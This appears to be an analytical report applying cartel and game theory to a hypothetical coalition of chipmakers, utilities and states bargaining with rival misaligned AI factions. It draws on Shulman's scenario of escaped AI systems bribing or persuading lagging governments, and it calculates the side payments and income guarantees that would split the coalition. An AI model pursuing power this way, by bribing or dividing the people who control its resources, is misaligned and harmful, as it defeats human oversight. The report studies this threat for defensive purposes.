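# Cartel Stability and a Human United Front Against Side Payments from AI Factions

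## The question and the terms it needs

A human united front is a hypothetical agreement among people, firms and states that control things AI systems need, such as chips, energy, labour and legal authority. Its members would deal with those systems only on common terms. The idea applies to a possible future in which several misaligned AI systems (systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) compete with one another for power and still depend on human suppliers. Economists have long studied sellers who act together, which they call cartels, and labour relations scholars have studied workers who do the same. Scholars in both fields keep returning to one weakness, which is that a single member can often do better by leaving the group than by staying, at least for a while.

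A small united front might have five members: two firms that make advanced chips, a company that supplies electricity, a union of technicians who build data centres, and a government that issues permits. Two AI factions, A and B, want what all five provide. The members agree that each chip firm will sell at most 10,000 chips a month to the factions, that inspectors may visit every site where the chips run, and that no member will sign a separate deal. A week later, faction A writes privately to the smaller chip firm, asking for 20,000 chips a month and no inspections. In return, it offers three times the agreed price and a chip design several years ahead of anything the larger firm has. Faction A adds that if the smaller firm declines, it will make the larger firm the same offer.

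In this report, an AI faction is an AI system, or a group of AI systems with shared goals, that competes with other such systems or groups for power and resources. A holder is a person, firm or state that controls a resource the factions need. The smaller firm's directors may find the letter hard to answer even if they dislike everything about it. If they refuse and the larger firm accepts, they give up the money and the design, and faction A still gets its chips.

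The five might want a better price. Their leverage is whatever they can obtain because the factions would lose something without them. In that case, they hope to get more by bargaining together than by underbidding one another. They might instead want to prevent an outcome that harms everyone, such as one faction gathering enough chips, factories and robots to stop needing people.

These aims can conflict. A front that bargains over price expects to sell the chips, and its members still earn something extra if it holds only partly. A front that exists to prevent a disaster may need to keep the chips where they are, and partial success may achieve nothing if faction A can get by with one supplier. Five holders could get an excellent price for their chips and still lose if those chips made them dispensable. A poor price hurts the holders, while a disaster would also hurt billions of people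 who have no place in the bargaining because they have nothing the factions want to buy.

### Where the scenario comes from

Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the long-run consequences of AI, described an offer of this kind in 2023, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He was discussing how AI systems that had escaped human control might gain physical power before they had robots and factories of their own. They could make threats, including the threat of biological weapons, or they could offer inducements. If the United States and its allies led in AI, an escaped system could ask governments that were behind (Shulman mentioned North Korea, China and Russia) for infrastructure and workers to build robots or server farms under its control. In exchange, it would supply the technology those governments needed to catch up.

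Shulman granted that the two sides would have trouble trusting each other, but thought that some of the goods could bring benefits the government could check at once. The offer would also come with the argument that if the government refused, the leading powers would carry on without it, or some other country or organisation would accept.

Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army, and hoped that even China or Russia would turn down such a Faustian bargain. But he conceded that an AI might avoid a refusal by posing as a human group that wanted to rent a server farm. Shulman replied that the AI could argue its case by pointing out that it had never chosen the officials it was supposed to obey. It could also promise to treat its partners well afterwards, which would be somewhat believable because the promise would be easy to keep. And it could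 tell several governments in turn that others might accept its offer.

Patel's doubt is most convincing when the request is for a robot army, and less so when the request looks like ordinary business. A chip firm that ships 10,000 extra units may not think it is arming anyone, and may not know who the buyer is. Shulman used history to support the claim that people would take such deals. The Spanish conquistadors were far too few to overthrow the Aztec empire alone. Most of the soldiers who brought it down were local people with grievances against it, and the Spanish later subjugated them too. Patel added the example of the British East India Company, which allied with some Indian kingdoms against others. These examples show that groups have sided with an outsider and been badly harmed by it later. But the outsider's strategy worked in both cases, so they are a poor guide to how often it fails.

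The scenario in this report differs from Shulman's in having at least two rival AI factions. In most of that conversation, the AI systems act together. Shulman discussed disunited factions only briefly, observing that two factions that fight may both lose ground to bystanders. Rival factions give holders more than one possible buyer, unless the rivals join forces, as the post *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* suggests they might.

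No misaligned AI factions of this kind are bargaining with humanity today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, February 2026) had contributions from more than 100 experts and the backing of 29 nations. According to Computer Weekly, it found that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of human control, and that there was too little evidence to determine when or how they might become able to. AI has advanced quickly since then, but there is still no record of a united front against AI factions, successful or not. The evidence has to come from theory and from analogy with cartels, unions and other coalitions whose opponents were human.

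### What the theory of cartels supplies

A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to restrict supply or fix terms so that all gain. Buyers pay more when there is less to buy, so to keep the price up, each member has to sell less than it would like to at that price. A member's quota is the most it has agreed to supply, which for each chip firm in the example is 10,000 chips a month. By raising the price, the quotas also increase what a member can earn by quietly exceeding its own quota while the others keep to theirs.

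Defection means breaking the common terms, openly or in secret, for example by exceeding a quota or skipping the inspections. Members of ordinary cartels defect without encouragement because the market already rewards them for it. The smaller chip firm has a further reason to defect, because faction A is offering it a side payment. A side payment is anything of value given to one member, outside the common terms, to change what that member does. The extra money and the chip design are both side payments, and a promise of protection after a takeover would be one too.

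The five holders are not quite a cartel, because they sell different things, one of them is a government, and their purpose may be to stop certain sales altogether. But as in a cartel, each member's best choice may depend on what the others do, and as with some cartels, an outsider would profit from a split. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) analyses the problem of such an outsider in general form. The outsider takes no part in the group's decision but suffers if the members cooperate, so it pays bribes, imposes penalties or sabotages their communication channels. The paper covers two standard games, an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

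### Two games the holders might be playing

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The dilemma also fits the two chip firms, each of which either keeps to the common terms or defects. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the smaller firm's payoff, the second is the larger firm's, and higher is better. The numbers come from Skyrms (2004), *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*.

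| Prisoner's dilemma | Larger firm keeps to the terms | Larger firm defects |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller firm keeps to the terms | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Smaller firm defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the larger firm keeps to the terms, the smaller firm gets 3 by defecting and 2 by keeping to them. If the larger firm defects, the smaller firm gets 1 by defecting and 0 by keeping to the terms. Defecting is better in both cases, so the smaller firm does not need to predict what the larger firm will do. The larger firm can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 2 each.

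A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S, in the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). T is the temptation payoff for defecting alone, R the reward when both cooperate, P the punishment when both defect, and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

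The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare, which is worth less but needs no help. Here is the same game applied to the chip firms, again with Skyrms's payoffs.

| Stag hunt | Larger firm keeps to the terms | Larger firm defects |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller firm keeps to the terms | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
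| Smaller firm defects | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now R is larger than T. If the larger firm keeps to the terms, the smaller firm gets 4 by doing the same and 3 by defecting. It prefers to defect only if it expects the larger firm to defect. There are two equilibria, one in which both firms keep to the terms and one in which both defect. Both firms prefer the first, but they can still miss it because keeping to the terms is riskier than defecting. If the smaller firm thinks its partner will keep to the terms with probability p, doing the same is worth 4p on average, while defecting is worth 3 for certain. Keeping to the terms is therefore the better choice only when p is above 75%. A firm that has no idea what the other will do, and so puts p at 50%, will defect.

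This problem gets worse as the number of holders grows. Suppose the payoffs stay the same, but all five holders must keep to the terms for the front to succeed. Each holder then needs to be more than 75% sure that the other four will all hold, which requires about 93% confidence in each of them if their choices are independent. If each is only 50% likely to hold, the chance that all four do is one in sixteen. Skyrms credits David Hume with recognizing in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot.

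Laboratory results are more encouraging than the arithmetic. In a series of experiments that Skyrms describes, hunting stag was the most common choice in the first round, even when it was the risky one. Over repeated rounds with changing partners, some groups moved to full cooperation and others to none, depending on how many members had cooperated at the start. This suggests that the early members of a front matter a good deal, although laboratory subjects differ greatly from firms and states that an outsider is offering to pay.

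The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are easy to confuse. In *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), the legal scholar Richard McAdams found more than 3,000 law review articles that mentioned the prisoner's dilemma and only 121 that mentioned the stag hunt or its other name, the assurance game. Several of the articles described a bank run as a prisoner's dilemma. McAdams objected that a depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in the bank has no reason to go to the trouble of withdrawing it, and that a run begins when depositors expect one. Members of a price-fixing conspiracy are often in the same position. If prosecutors cannot prove even a minor offence without a confession, everyone goes free as long as everyone stays silent. No one then has a reason to confess until someone else seems likely to.

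The holders need a different remedy in a prisoner's dilemma than in a stag hunt. Reassurance doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that is certain of its partner's loyalty still earns more by defecting. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing defectors. In a stag hunt, the payoffs already favour loyalty among members who trust one another, so the members need good reason for that trust. Public commitments or accounts open to inspection might give them one.

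Patel's doubt in the exchange with Shulman amounts to saying that R is larger than T, so a government that expected all the others to refuse would gain nothing by helping a hostile AI. That may well be right, but the front could still collapse. If a government is persuaded that others will accept, it has a reason to defect even in a stag hunt.

A side payment can also turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose faction A adds 2 to the payoff of a firm that defects alone, and adds nothing if both defect. In the stag hunt table, the lone defector now gets 5, against 4 for staying loyal, while two defectors still get 3 each. Trusting each other is then no longer enough to keep the firms loyal, because each gains by defecting even if it expects the other to stay loyal. Skyrms shows that the reverse can also happen, with repeated dealings turning a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

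The holders' aim partly determines which game they start in. Bargaining over price tends towards the prisoner's dilemma because, as in any cartel, extra sales are most profitable when everyone else is holding back. Preventing a disaster looks more like a stag hunt if a single defection would cause it, because the defector would suffer along with everyone else.

An exception is a holder that expects to end up ahead of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the philosopher Philip Pettit, describes a "foul dealer" as a party whose lone defection leaves the others worse off than if everyone had defected. Pettit's example is a party that keeps its weapons when all the rest disarm, and a lagging state that took Shulman's deal in the hope of dominating its neighbours would be another. If the front could survive the loss of one member, the temptation to defect returns for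 every holder, since each could take the side payment and count on the rest to keep the world safe.

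## Which resources matter and how many holders must join

Whether a united front can survive losing a member depends on what that member supplies and who else supplies it. An electricity company that leaves gives faction A something it could probably have bought from dozens of other suppliers. But if the only maker of an essential machine leaves, the remaining members may have nothing useful left to withhold.

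### What the factions would need

An AI system runs on chips, so a faction that wants more copies of itself, or a more capable successor, needs more chips. That gives it an interest in chip factories and the machines inside them. The chips need electricity, and data centres to house, cool and connect them. Until robots can do the work, a faction also needs people to put up the buildings, lay the cables and replace what breaks.

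An AI faction would also need legal permission, such as building permits, grid connections, export licences and the right to own property. It might get some of this by posing as an ordinary company, as Patel suggested. Armed force matters because a government that objected to a data centre could seize or bomb it. A faction with no soldiers would want a state to protect the site, and one state with nuclear weapons might be enough.

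Some of these resources have a great many holders. Millions of people could do construction work, and power companies operate all over the world. If one country is short of electricity, another may have plenty. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's vast expansion of its power supply as its advantage over the United States. Legal permission and armed force are held mostly by about 200 states. Each has a near-monopoly inside its borders and little authority outside them, so a faction that fails in one country can try another. Advanced chips depend on far fewer holders.

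### The chip supply chain

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, and the most advanced of these use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. According to the market research firm TrendForce (2025), the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines for volume production. China cannot make them, and export controls stop it from buying them. It is starting to make machines of the previous generation, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Sterling, in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*, reported Chinese plans for five advanced DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML shipped 131 of that type in 2025.

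China is further from making its own EUV machines. The Chinese start-up Langdao Silex has unveiled a prototype EUV light source and promises to sell it within three to five years. But the light source is only one part of the machine, and experts doubt that China could develop a viable machine within a decade, according to Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. Chinese firms have done much better with other chipmaking tools, replacing many foreign machines for etching, deposition and polishing with domestic ones, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*. A front of companies that make etching machines would therefore have much less bargaining power than ASML alone.

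Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but pay a foundry to manufacture them. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC had a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures cover simple chips as well as advanced ones. TSMC has rivals in the most advanced chips, since Intel and Samsung both brought new 2-nanometre chips to market before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

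AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor quickly. Three firms took almost all HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. SK hynix had 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, as Jie reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (2026). Samsung had only 21% the quarter before. Even with only three members, a cartel with quotas has to agree on how much each firm sells, which is hard when shares change so fast.

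China's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that its chips will remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. If Huawei can use only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei has shelved the global launch of its AI chips because demand in China exceeds supply (Shilov, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026), so buyers elsewhere may get none for now.

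In November 2026, Epoch AI compared one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate Horinger's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, meaning that its chips can, on paper, do as much work as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

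Even Horinger does not run on purely Chinese technology. Most of its chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C. Epoch AI cites a teardown of that model that found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix, the kind of parts that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled. The site therefore relied partly on the same suppliers it would have to replace.

All these figures measure how hard it is to match the leader. Getting enough chips for a particular purpose may be much easier. A faction that only wants to survive and run a few copies of itself might need just a tenth of Horinger, while one whose rival controls something like Colossus 2 might need more than all of it. Rivalry between factions therefore gives more leverage to the firms that make the best chips.

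Withholding costs those firms money. Sterling reported that ASML expected about €9 billion of revenue from China in 2026, a fifth of its total, even under the existing controls. He also quoted the researcher Sanne van der Lugt, who thought the controls had created a business case for Chinese lithography. A front that refused to sell would create the same business case for anyone able to compete with it. Refusing to sell new machines also leaves the old ones running, although they need maintenance. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would ban the servicing of advanced DUV machines already installed at leading Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware expects that this would directly hurt advanced chip production there.

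### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two goods substitutes if a rise in the price of one increases demand for the other, as with memory from SK hynix and Samsung. Two goods are complements if a rise in the price of one reduces demand for the other, as with chips and the electricity that runs them. A faction has to win over only one of n holders if any of them can meet its need, but all n if it needs something from each.

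Suppose each of five holders independently has a 90% chance of refusing faction A's offer. If they sell perfect substitutes, faction A needs only one of them. The front then holds only if all five refuse, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If faction A needs all five, the front fails only if all five accept, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. In practice their decisions would not be independent, because an argument or threat that sways one holder may sway the rest. If all five always made the same choice, the front would hold 90% of the time in both cases.

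The chip supply chain combines the two patterns. The steps are complements, because an AI chip needs lithography, a foundry and memory, but the firms within a step are substitutes. A faction needs one willing firm at every step, so a front can succeed by holding completely at any single step. With the same 90% chance of refusal, a front consisting of ASML alone would hold 90% of the time, and a front of the three large HBM makers 73% of the time. A front that included all four firms would hold about 97% of the time. If only two of the three HBM makers joined ASML, they would add nothing, as the faction could buy its memory from the third. (The calculation ignores existing stocks and Chinese substitutes, both of which help the faction.)

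When resources are complements, each holder can also hold out for a higher price. Suppose a data centre is worth 100 to faction A and requires five holders, four of whom have agreed to accept 10 each on completion. The fifth can ask for anything up to 60. Every holder would like to be the fifth, so the talks may drag on or collapse even if all of them want to sell. The delay might suit a front that wanted to stop the data centre, but it lasts only until the holders agree on a price. Stopping the project for good requires a holder who will refuse any price, and faction A will get its data centre if each holder leaves the refusal to someone else.

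### When a member does better outside

Cartel theory has a standard test for whether a group of a given size will hold together. Suppose that k firms in an industry belong to a cartel. Let M(k) be the profit of each member and O(k) the profit of each firm outside it. In *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983), the economist Claude d'Aspremont and co-authors called a cartel stable if it met two conditions:

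- Internal stability: M(k) ≥ O(k − 1), so no member gains by leaving.
- External stability: O(k) ≥ M(k + 1), so no outsider gains by joining.

The French economist Augustin Cournot's 1838 model makes the conditions easy to calculate. In an example with five identical firms that have no costs, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price is 1 − Q, where Q is their total output. A cartel of all five acts as one seller and earns Q(1 − Q), which is highest when Q is 1/2. The price is then also 1/2, the total profit is 1/4, and each member gets 0.05.

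Suppose that one firm leaves and the other four stay together. The market then has two sellers, the leaver and the smaller cartel. If one seller produces q, the other does best by producing (1 − q)/2, so both are doing their best only when each produces 1/3. The price falls to 1/3 and each seller earns 1/9, or about 0.111. The leaver keeps all of its 1/9, which is more than twice what it earned as a member. The four firms that stayed split theirs and get about 0.028 each.

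*On the Difficulty of Collusion* (Cheikbossian and Mahenc, 2018) gives the general formulas for a cartel with one outsider, and the same method works for smaller cartels. If k of the five firms form a cartel, they face 5 − k outsiders. The cartel acts as one seller, so there are 6 − k sellers, and each earns 1/(7 − k)².

| Firms in the cartel | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | A member that left would earn |
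|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.050 | – | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.111 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.063 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| No cartel | – | 0.028 | – |

In every row, a member gains by leaving, so no cartel of any size is internally stable. After the first member leaves, the other four earn exactly what they would have earned without a cartel.

The test depends heavily on the assumption that a firm thinking of leaving expects the others to stay. If the cartel dissolved as soon as one firm left, the leaver would earn 0.028 instead of 0.111 and would do better to remain. The firm has some reason to fear this, since the table shows that each of the remaining four would gain by leaving next. A firm that looked only one step ahead would overlook this risk and leave.

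Some real cartels have still carried on with important producers outside them. Cheikbossian and Mahenc give the example of the vitamin B1 cartel, whose share of the world market fell from 70% to 52% in three years because Chinese suppliers did not belong. They also cite a 1989 study of 54 international cartel breakdowns, in which new entrants caused about a third and cheating caused another third. OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, has also continued after members left.

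The arithmetic is the same for complements, but the effect on the buyer is different. Cournot's example was copper and zinc, which manufacturers combine to make brass. Suppose a faction needs one unit from each of five holders to make a set, and buys 1 − P sets when the five prices add up to P. Each holder earns its own price times 1 − P. This is the earlier formula with prices in place of quantities, so a holder that leaves the group to set its own price still raises its profit from 0.05 to 0.111.

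When the sellers offer substitutes, one seller's departure from the group increases total sales from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers the price. When they offer complements, it raises the price of a set from 1/2 to 2/3 and cuts sales from 1/2 to 1/3. A faction would therefore have reason to pay a chip firm to leave a group of chip firms, but not to pay a power company to leave a group of complementary suppliers, unless the company also agreed to supply the faction on better terms.

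### Why voluntary agreements tend to be small

Like an environmental treaty, a front that exists to prevent a disaster benefits people who never joined. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that no third party can enforce, so countries take part only if it suits them. In both of the models he used, such treaties did little to improve on no cooperation when many countries shared the resource.

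Suppose, for example, that ten countries share the same air. Each tonne of pollution cut by any country is worth 1 to each of the ten, and cutting x tonnes costs a country x²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 tonne, because any further cut would cost it more than the benefit it receives. In a treaty with k members, each cuts k tonnes, because the members take account of the benefit to all k of them. Each country gains 9.5 without a treaty and 50 if all ten sign.

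But a country that leaves the full treaty gains 81.5, because it avoids nearly all the cost and still benefits from the cleaner air the other nine provide. Leaving also pays when the treaty has anywhere from nine members down to four. With three, a member gains 11.5 whether it stays or leaves, so the treaty just holds. Three is also the largest stable size if there are 200 countries.

The numbers depend on the assumptions. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) analysed a prisoner's dilemma with many players and concluded that only a "small" number of countries could sustain full cooperation. Depending on the problem, three countries could be too many or 200 could still count as small.

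In the pollution example, nine countries can still achieve a lot without the tenth. The three HBM makers may not be able to do the same without one of their number, because a faction might need only one of them. Their choice would then be closer to the stag hunt, and a firm that feared the disaster enough would have a reason to stay that a polluting country lacks. But an AI faction could also pay a firm to stay out, and nobody pays countries to do that in the pollution example.

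Holders might also form two fronts, perhaps one around the United States and the other around China. According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, two agreements are stable if each is profitable, internally stable and externally stable, and no member of either wants to switch to the other. Barrett's result still held with a second agreement when the number of countries was large.

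### Park and Tegmark's model of human disunity

The theories so far are about whether a group will hold together. In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) also ask how much unity improves the chance of winning. Their model has two sides, a movement to prevent AI from replacing people and one that favours replacement. The second side consists of companies and their supporters rather than AI systems with their own goals, but the mathematics would be the same for AI factions.

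The human side has m parts and the other side has n. The strength parameter, s, is the total strength of the other side divided by that of the human side. The two sides fight one battle after another, each between one part of each side. Dividing a side makes its parts weaker, so the humans win each battle with probability 1/(1 + sm/n). They win the whole conflict if they get n battles ahead, and lose it if they fall m battles behind. If x stands for sm/n, their overall chance of winning is

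q = (1 − xᵐ) / (1 − xᵐ⁺ⁿ),

or m/(m + n) when x is exactly 1. With n = 10, the formula gives these chances:

| Human side | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Two parts | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Five parts | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.001 |

When the sides are equally strong, a human side split into five parts does slightly better than a united one. The united side wins each battle with probability 0.91, but loses everything if it loses the first. Five parts win each battle with probability only 0.67, but must fall five battles behind before they lose. At s = 4 these reserves no longer help, because five separate parts win only a third of their battles. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is always best once s is large enough. With n = 10, the threshold is about s = 2.5.

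Disunity helps at s = 1 because of a questionable rule that lets a divided movement survive more defeats than a united one. The advantage also depends on the other side being split into ten. Against a single opponent of equal strength, a united human side wins half the time, while one split into five parts wins only a fifth of the time. At s = 4, a united human side wins with probability 0.60 against ten parts but only 0.20 against one. If this is even roughly right, holders have a lot to lose if AI factions ally.

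The model then asks whether people would agree to unite. Moving from m₀ parts to a smaller number, m₁, requires a unanimous vote. If the vote passes, each member pays a cost c, and if the humans win, each receives a benefit b in every later period. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a member gives to next period's payoff relative to today's. A member votes for unity if

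[δ/(1 − δ)] × (b/c) × [q(m₁) − q(m₀)] ≥ 1.

At s = 4, moving from five parts to one raises the chance of winning by about 0.60. A patient member, with a δ of 0.95, will agree if b is at least 9% of c. A member with a δ of 0.5, whom Park and Tegmark call myopic, will agree only if b is at least 1.67 times c. They call a member naive if it underestimates b relative to c, and collaborationist if it thinks b is negative, meaning it expects to gain from a human defeat.

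Members can also misjudge s. Defeatists overestimate it and think they would lose even if united, while complacent members underestimate it and think they would win without uniting. In this model, someone who believes that s is 1 when it is 4 would choose five parts over one even if uniting had no drawbacks, which would reduce the chance of winning from 0.60 to about 0.001.

The historical support is weaker than the mathematics. Park and Tegmark discuss Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter group that the packaging industry set up. Its advertisements presented waste as a personal responsibility, and in their account this divided environmentalists who wanted to pick up litter from those who wanted companies to produce less packaging. The example fits the model, but they chose it as an illustration, so it cannot show how often such campaigns succeed.

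In that example, the industry divided its opponents through persuasion rather than payment. The model has no explicit side payments either. A member's payoff depends only on b, c, δ and the chance of winning, and no one can offer it money to vote against unity. The closest case is the collaborationist, since a promise of rewards after a takeover could make b negative. But a side payment can also win over a member that sincerely wants the humans to win.

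To add one to the model, let δ be 0.95, b be 1 and c be 5, with s still at 4. Unity is then worth 19 × 0.60 − 5, or about 6.4, to each of five members. Because the vote has to be unanimous, a faction can block the agreement by paying one member slightly more than 6.4 to vote no. The other four lose about 25.5 in total and receive nothing from the faction.

The model also leaves out members that vote for unity, collect a side payment and break the terms in secret. It treats all parts of the human side as equally strong, so ASML has the same weight as a power company. A real front could drop the unanimity rule and go ahead without a member that had sold its vote. That would work if the member were one of many power companies, but would help little if it were ASML.

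## When a member gains by breaking ranks

In the example of five identical firms, each member gains by leaving the cartel if it expects the others to carry on without it. Members who deal with one another year after year can change that expectation by making it known that a single breach will end the agreement for everyone. A firm tempted to leave then has to weigh one very good year against all the poorer years that would follow.

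### One good year against all the later ones

Suppose that the smaller chip firm earns c in every year in which all the members keep to the common terms. If it cheats while the others hold, it earns d in that year, and once the front has collapsed it earns p a year. Cheating pays at first and collapse hurts, so d is larger than c, and c is larger than p. (The letters have nothing to do with the b and c of Park and Tegmark's model.)

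The other members follow a trigger strategy, which means that they keep to the terms until somebody breaks them and never cooperate again after that. Mariuzzo (2021), in *Collusion and Cartels*, works out when this threat is enough. Each year of waiting multiplies a payoff by the discount factor, δ, so a firm that always holds gets

c + δc + δ²c + … = c/(1 − δ).

A firm that cheats gets d once and p in every later year, which comes to

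d + δp/(1 − δ).

The firm holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ turns this into c ≥ (1 − δ)d + δp, and solving for δ gives the no-cheating condition:

δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

If c is 10, d is 15 and p is 5, the threshold is 5/10, or 0.5. A firm with a δ of 0.9, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 11%, is well above it. Holding is worth 100 to that firm, and cheating is worth 15 + 45 = 60.

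The discount factor also has to allow for the chance that the dealings will end. If the firm thinks there is a 50% chance each year that the contest between the factions will end, and with it the demand for its chips, its effective δ falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and it cheats. A known final year undermines cooperation even more, because nobody can punish a breach in that year. Everyone therefore cheats then, which leaves nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and so on back to the start. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives this as the classic result for a prisoner's dilemma of fixed length, but adds that people in experiments often cooperate anyway.

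The condition is harder to meet with more members, because each has a smaller share of the cartel's profit to lose. When n firms compete by choosing quantities, as in the Cournot example, Mariuzzo's threshold is (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1), which is 0.53 for two firms, 0.64 for five and 0.75 for ten. When firms compete on price and the slightest discount wins the whole market, the threshold is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.8 for five firms and 0.9 for ten.

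Firms that fall short of the threshold can still sustain a looser quota. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a course chapter on cartels, shows how to find the tightest quota that impatient firms will respect. With a δ of 0.5, each of the five Cournot firms would break the ideal quota of 0.1, but they would keep to a quota of about 0.119. Each firm would then earn 0.048, compared with 0.050 under the ideal quota and 0.028 with no cartel. A front that wants money can therefore loosen its quota by almost a fifth and lose only about 4% of its profit. This wouldn't help a front trying to keep chips away from faction A, because the looser quota would let through chips it wanted to withhold.

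### Adding a payment from outside

Faction A now offers the firm a single payment, b, on top of whatever it earns by cheating. The payoff in the year of cheating rises from 15 to 15 + b, and the threshold becomes

(5 + b)/(10 + b).

A payment of 10 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, and a payment of 40 raises it to 0.9. A firm with a δ of 0.9 gets 100 by holding and 60 by cheating, before any payment, so it resists any b up to 40. Faction A would have to pay it more than four years' earnings to make it cheat.

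The strength of that defence depends on the other members noticing the breach within the year and then carrying out their threat permanently.

### Milder and harsher punishments

Permanent punishment of this kind goes back to Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). After any breach, the players return to the equilibrium of the one-shot game and stay there. The threat is credible in one sense, since a member gains nothing by cooperating once the others have stopped. But carrying it out also hurts the loyal members, who fall from 10 a year to 5 along with the defector. They would all do better to overlook the breach and start again.

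If the firm expects the other members to end the punishment after a while, the threat deters it much less. With a δ of 0.9, the firm resists a payment b of up to 24 if the punishment lasts ten years, up to 13 if it lasts five, and less than 4 if it lasts two. If the punishment lasts only one year, the firm cheats even without a payment from faction A.

Punishments can also be harsher than Friedman's. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, introduced optimal penal codes, in which the players respond to a breach by switching to whichever equilibrium is worst for the defector. In a cartel, this can be a stick-and-carrot punishment, in which all the firms flood the market and sell at a loss for a short time, then return to their quotas. If any firm fails to take part in the flooding, the punishment starts again, so even the loyal firms have a reason to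 take part.

In MIT OpenCourseWare's Cournot model, a stick of this kind lowers the threshold for five firms from 0.64 to 0.44. Suppose the others could hold the chip firm to the equivalent of 0 a year instead of 5. Its threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.33, and with a δ of 0.9 it would resist a b of up to 85 instead of 40. Holders might manage this if they also provided the firm's essential supplies, such as lithography machines.

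An ordinary cartel cannot push the payoff of a member that breaks ranks much below 0, because a firm that expects only losses can shut down. Fudenberg and Maskin define a player's reservation value as the lowest payoff the other players can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. No equilibrium gives a player a lower average payoff than this.

### Insuring the defector

Faction A could offer a different kind of deal. Instead of a larger b, it could guarantee the firm an income of w in every year after the front collapses, and make up the difference if the firm earns less. In the no-cheating condition, w then takes the place of p:

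δ ≥ (15 − 10)/(15 − w).

When w is 8, the threshold is 0.71. When w is 10, it reaches 1, so no δ below 1 is high enough. The firm gets 15 in the year it cheats, and in every later year it gets at least what it would have earned by staying loyal, so it has no reason to stay, however much it cares about the future.

The table gives the most that firms of different patience would turn down, for each kind of offer on its own.

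| Firm's δ | Largest single payment it resists | Highest guaranteed income it resists |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 6.67 |
| 0.80 | 15 | 8.75 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 9.44 |
| 0.95 | 90 | 9.74 |
| 0.99 | 490 | 9.95 |

Patience is a strong defence against a single payment. The firm compares the payment with the future income it would lose, and a more patient firm values that income more. A guarantee replaces the lost income, and a patient firm values the replacement as highly as the original. Faction A doesn't need to know how patient a firm is, because an offer of 10 a year is enough for any of them.

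The other holders also cannot repair the damage with a harsher punishment, because the guarantee raises the firm's reservation value to 10. A harsher punishment only makes the guarantee more expensive for faction A. If the other holders cut the firm's own earnings from 5 to 0, faction A has to pay it 10 a year instead of 5.

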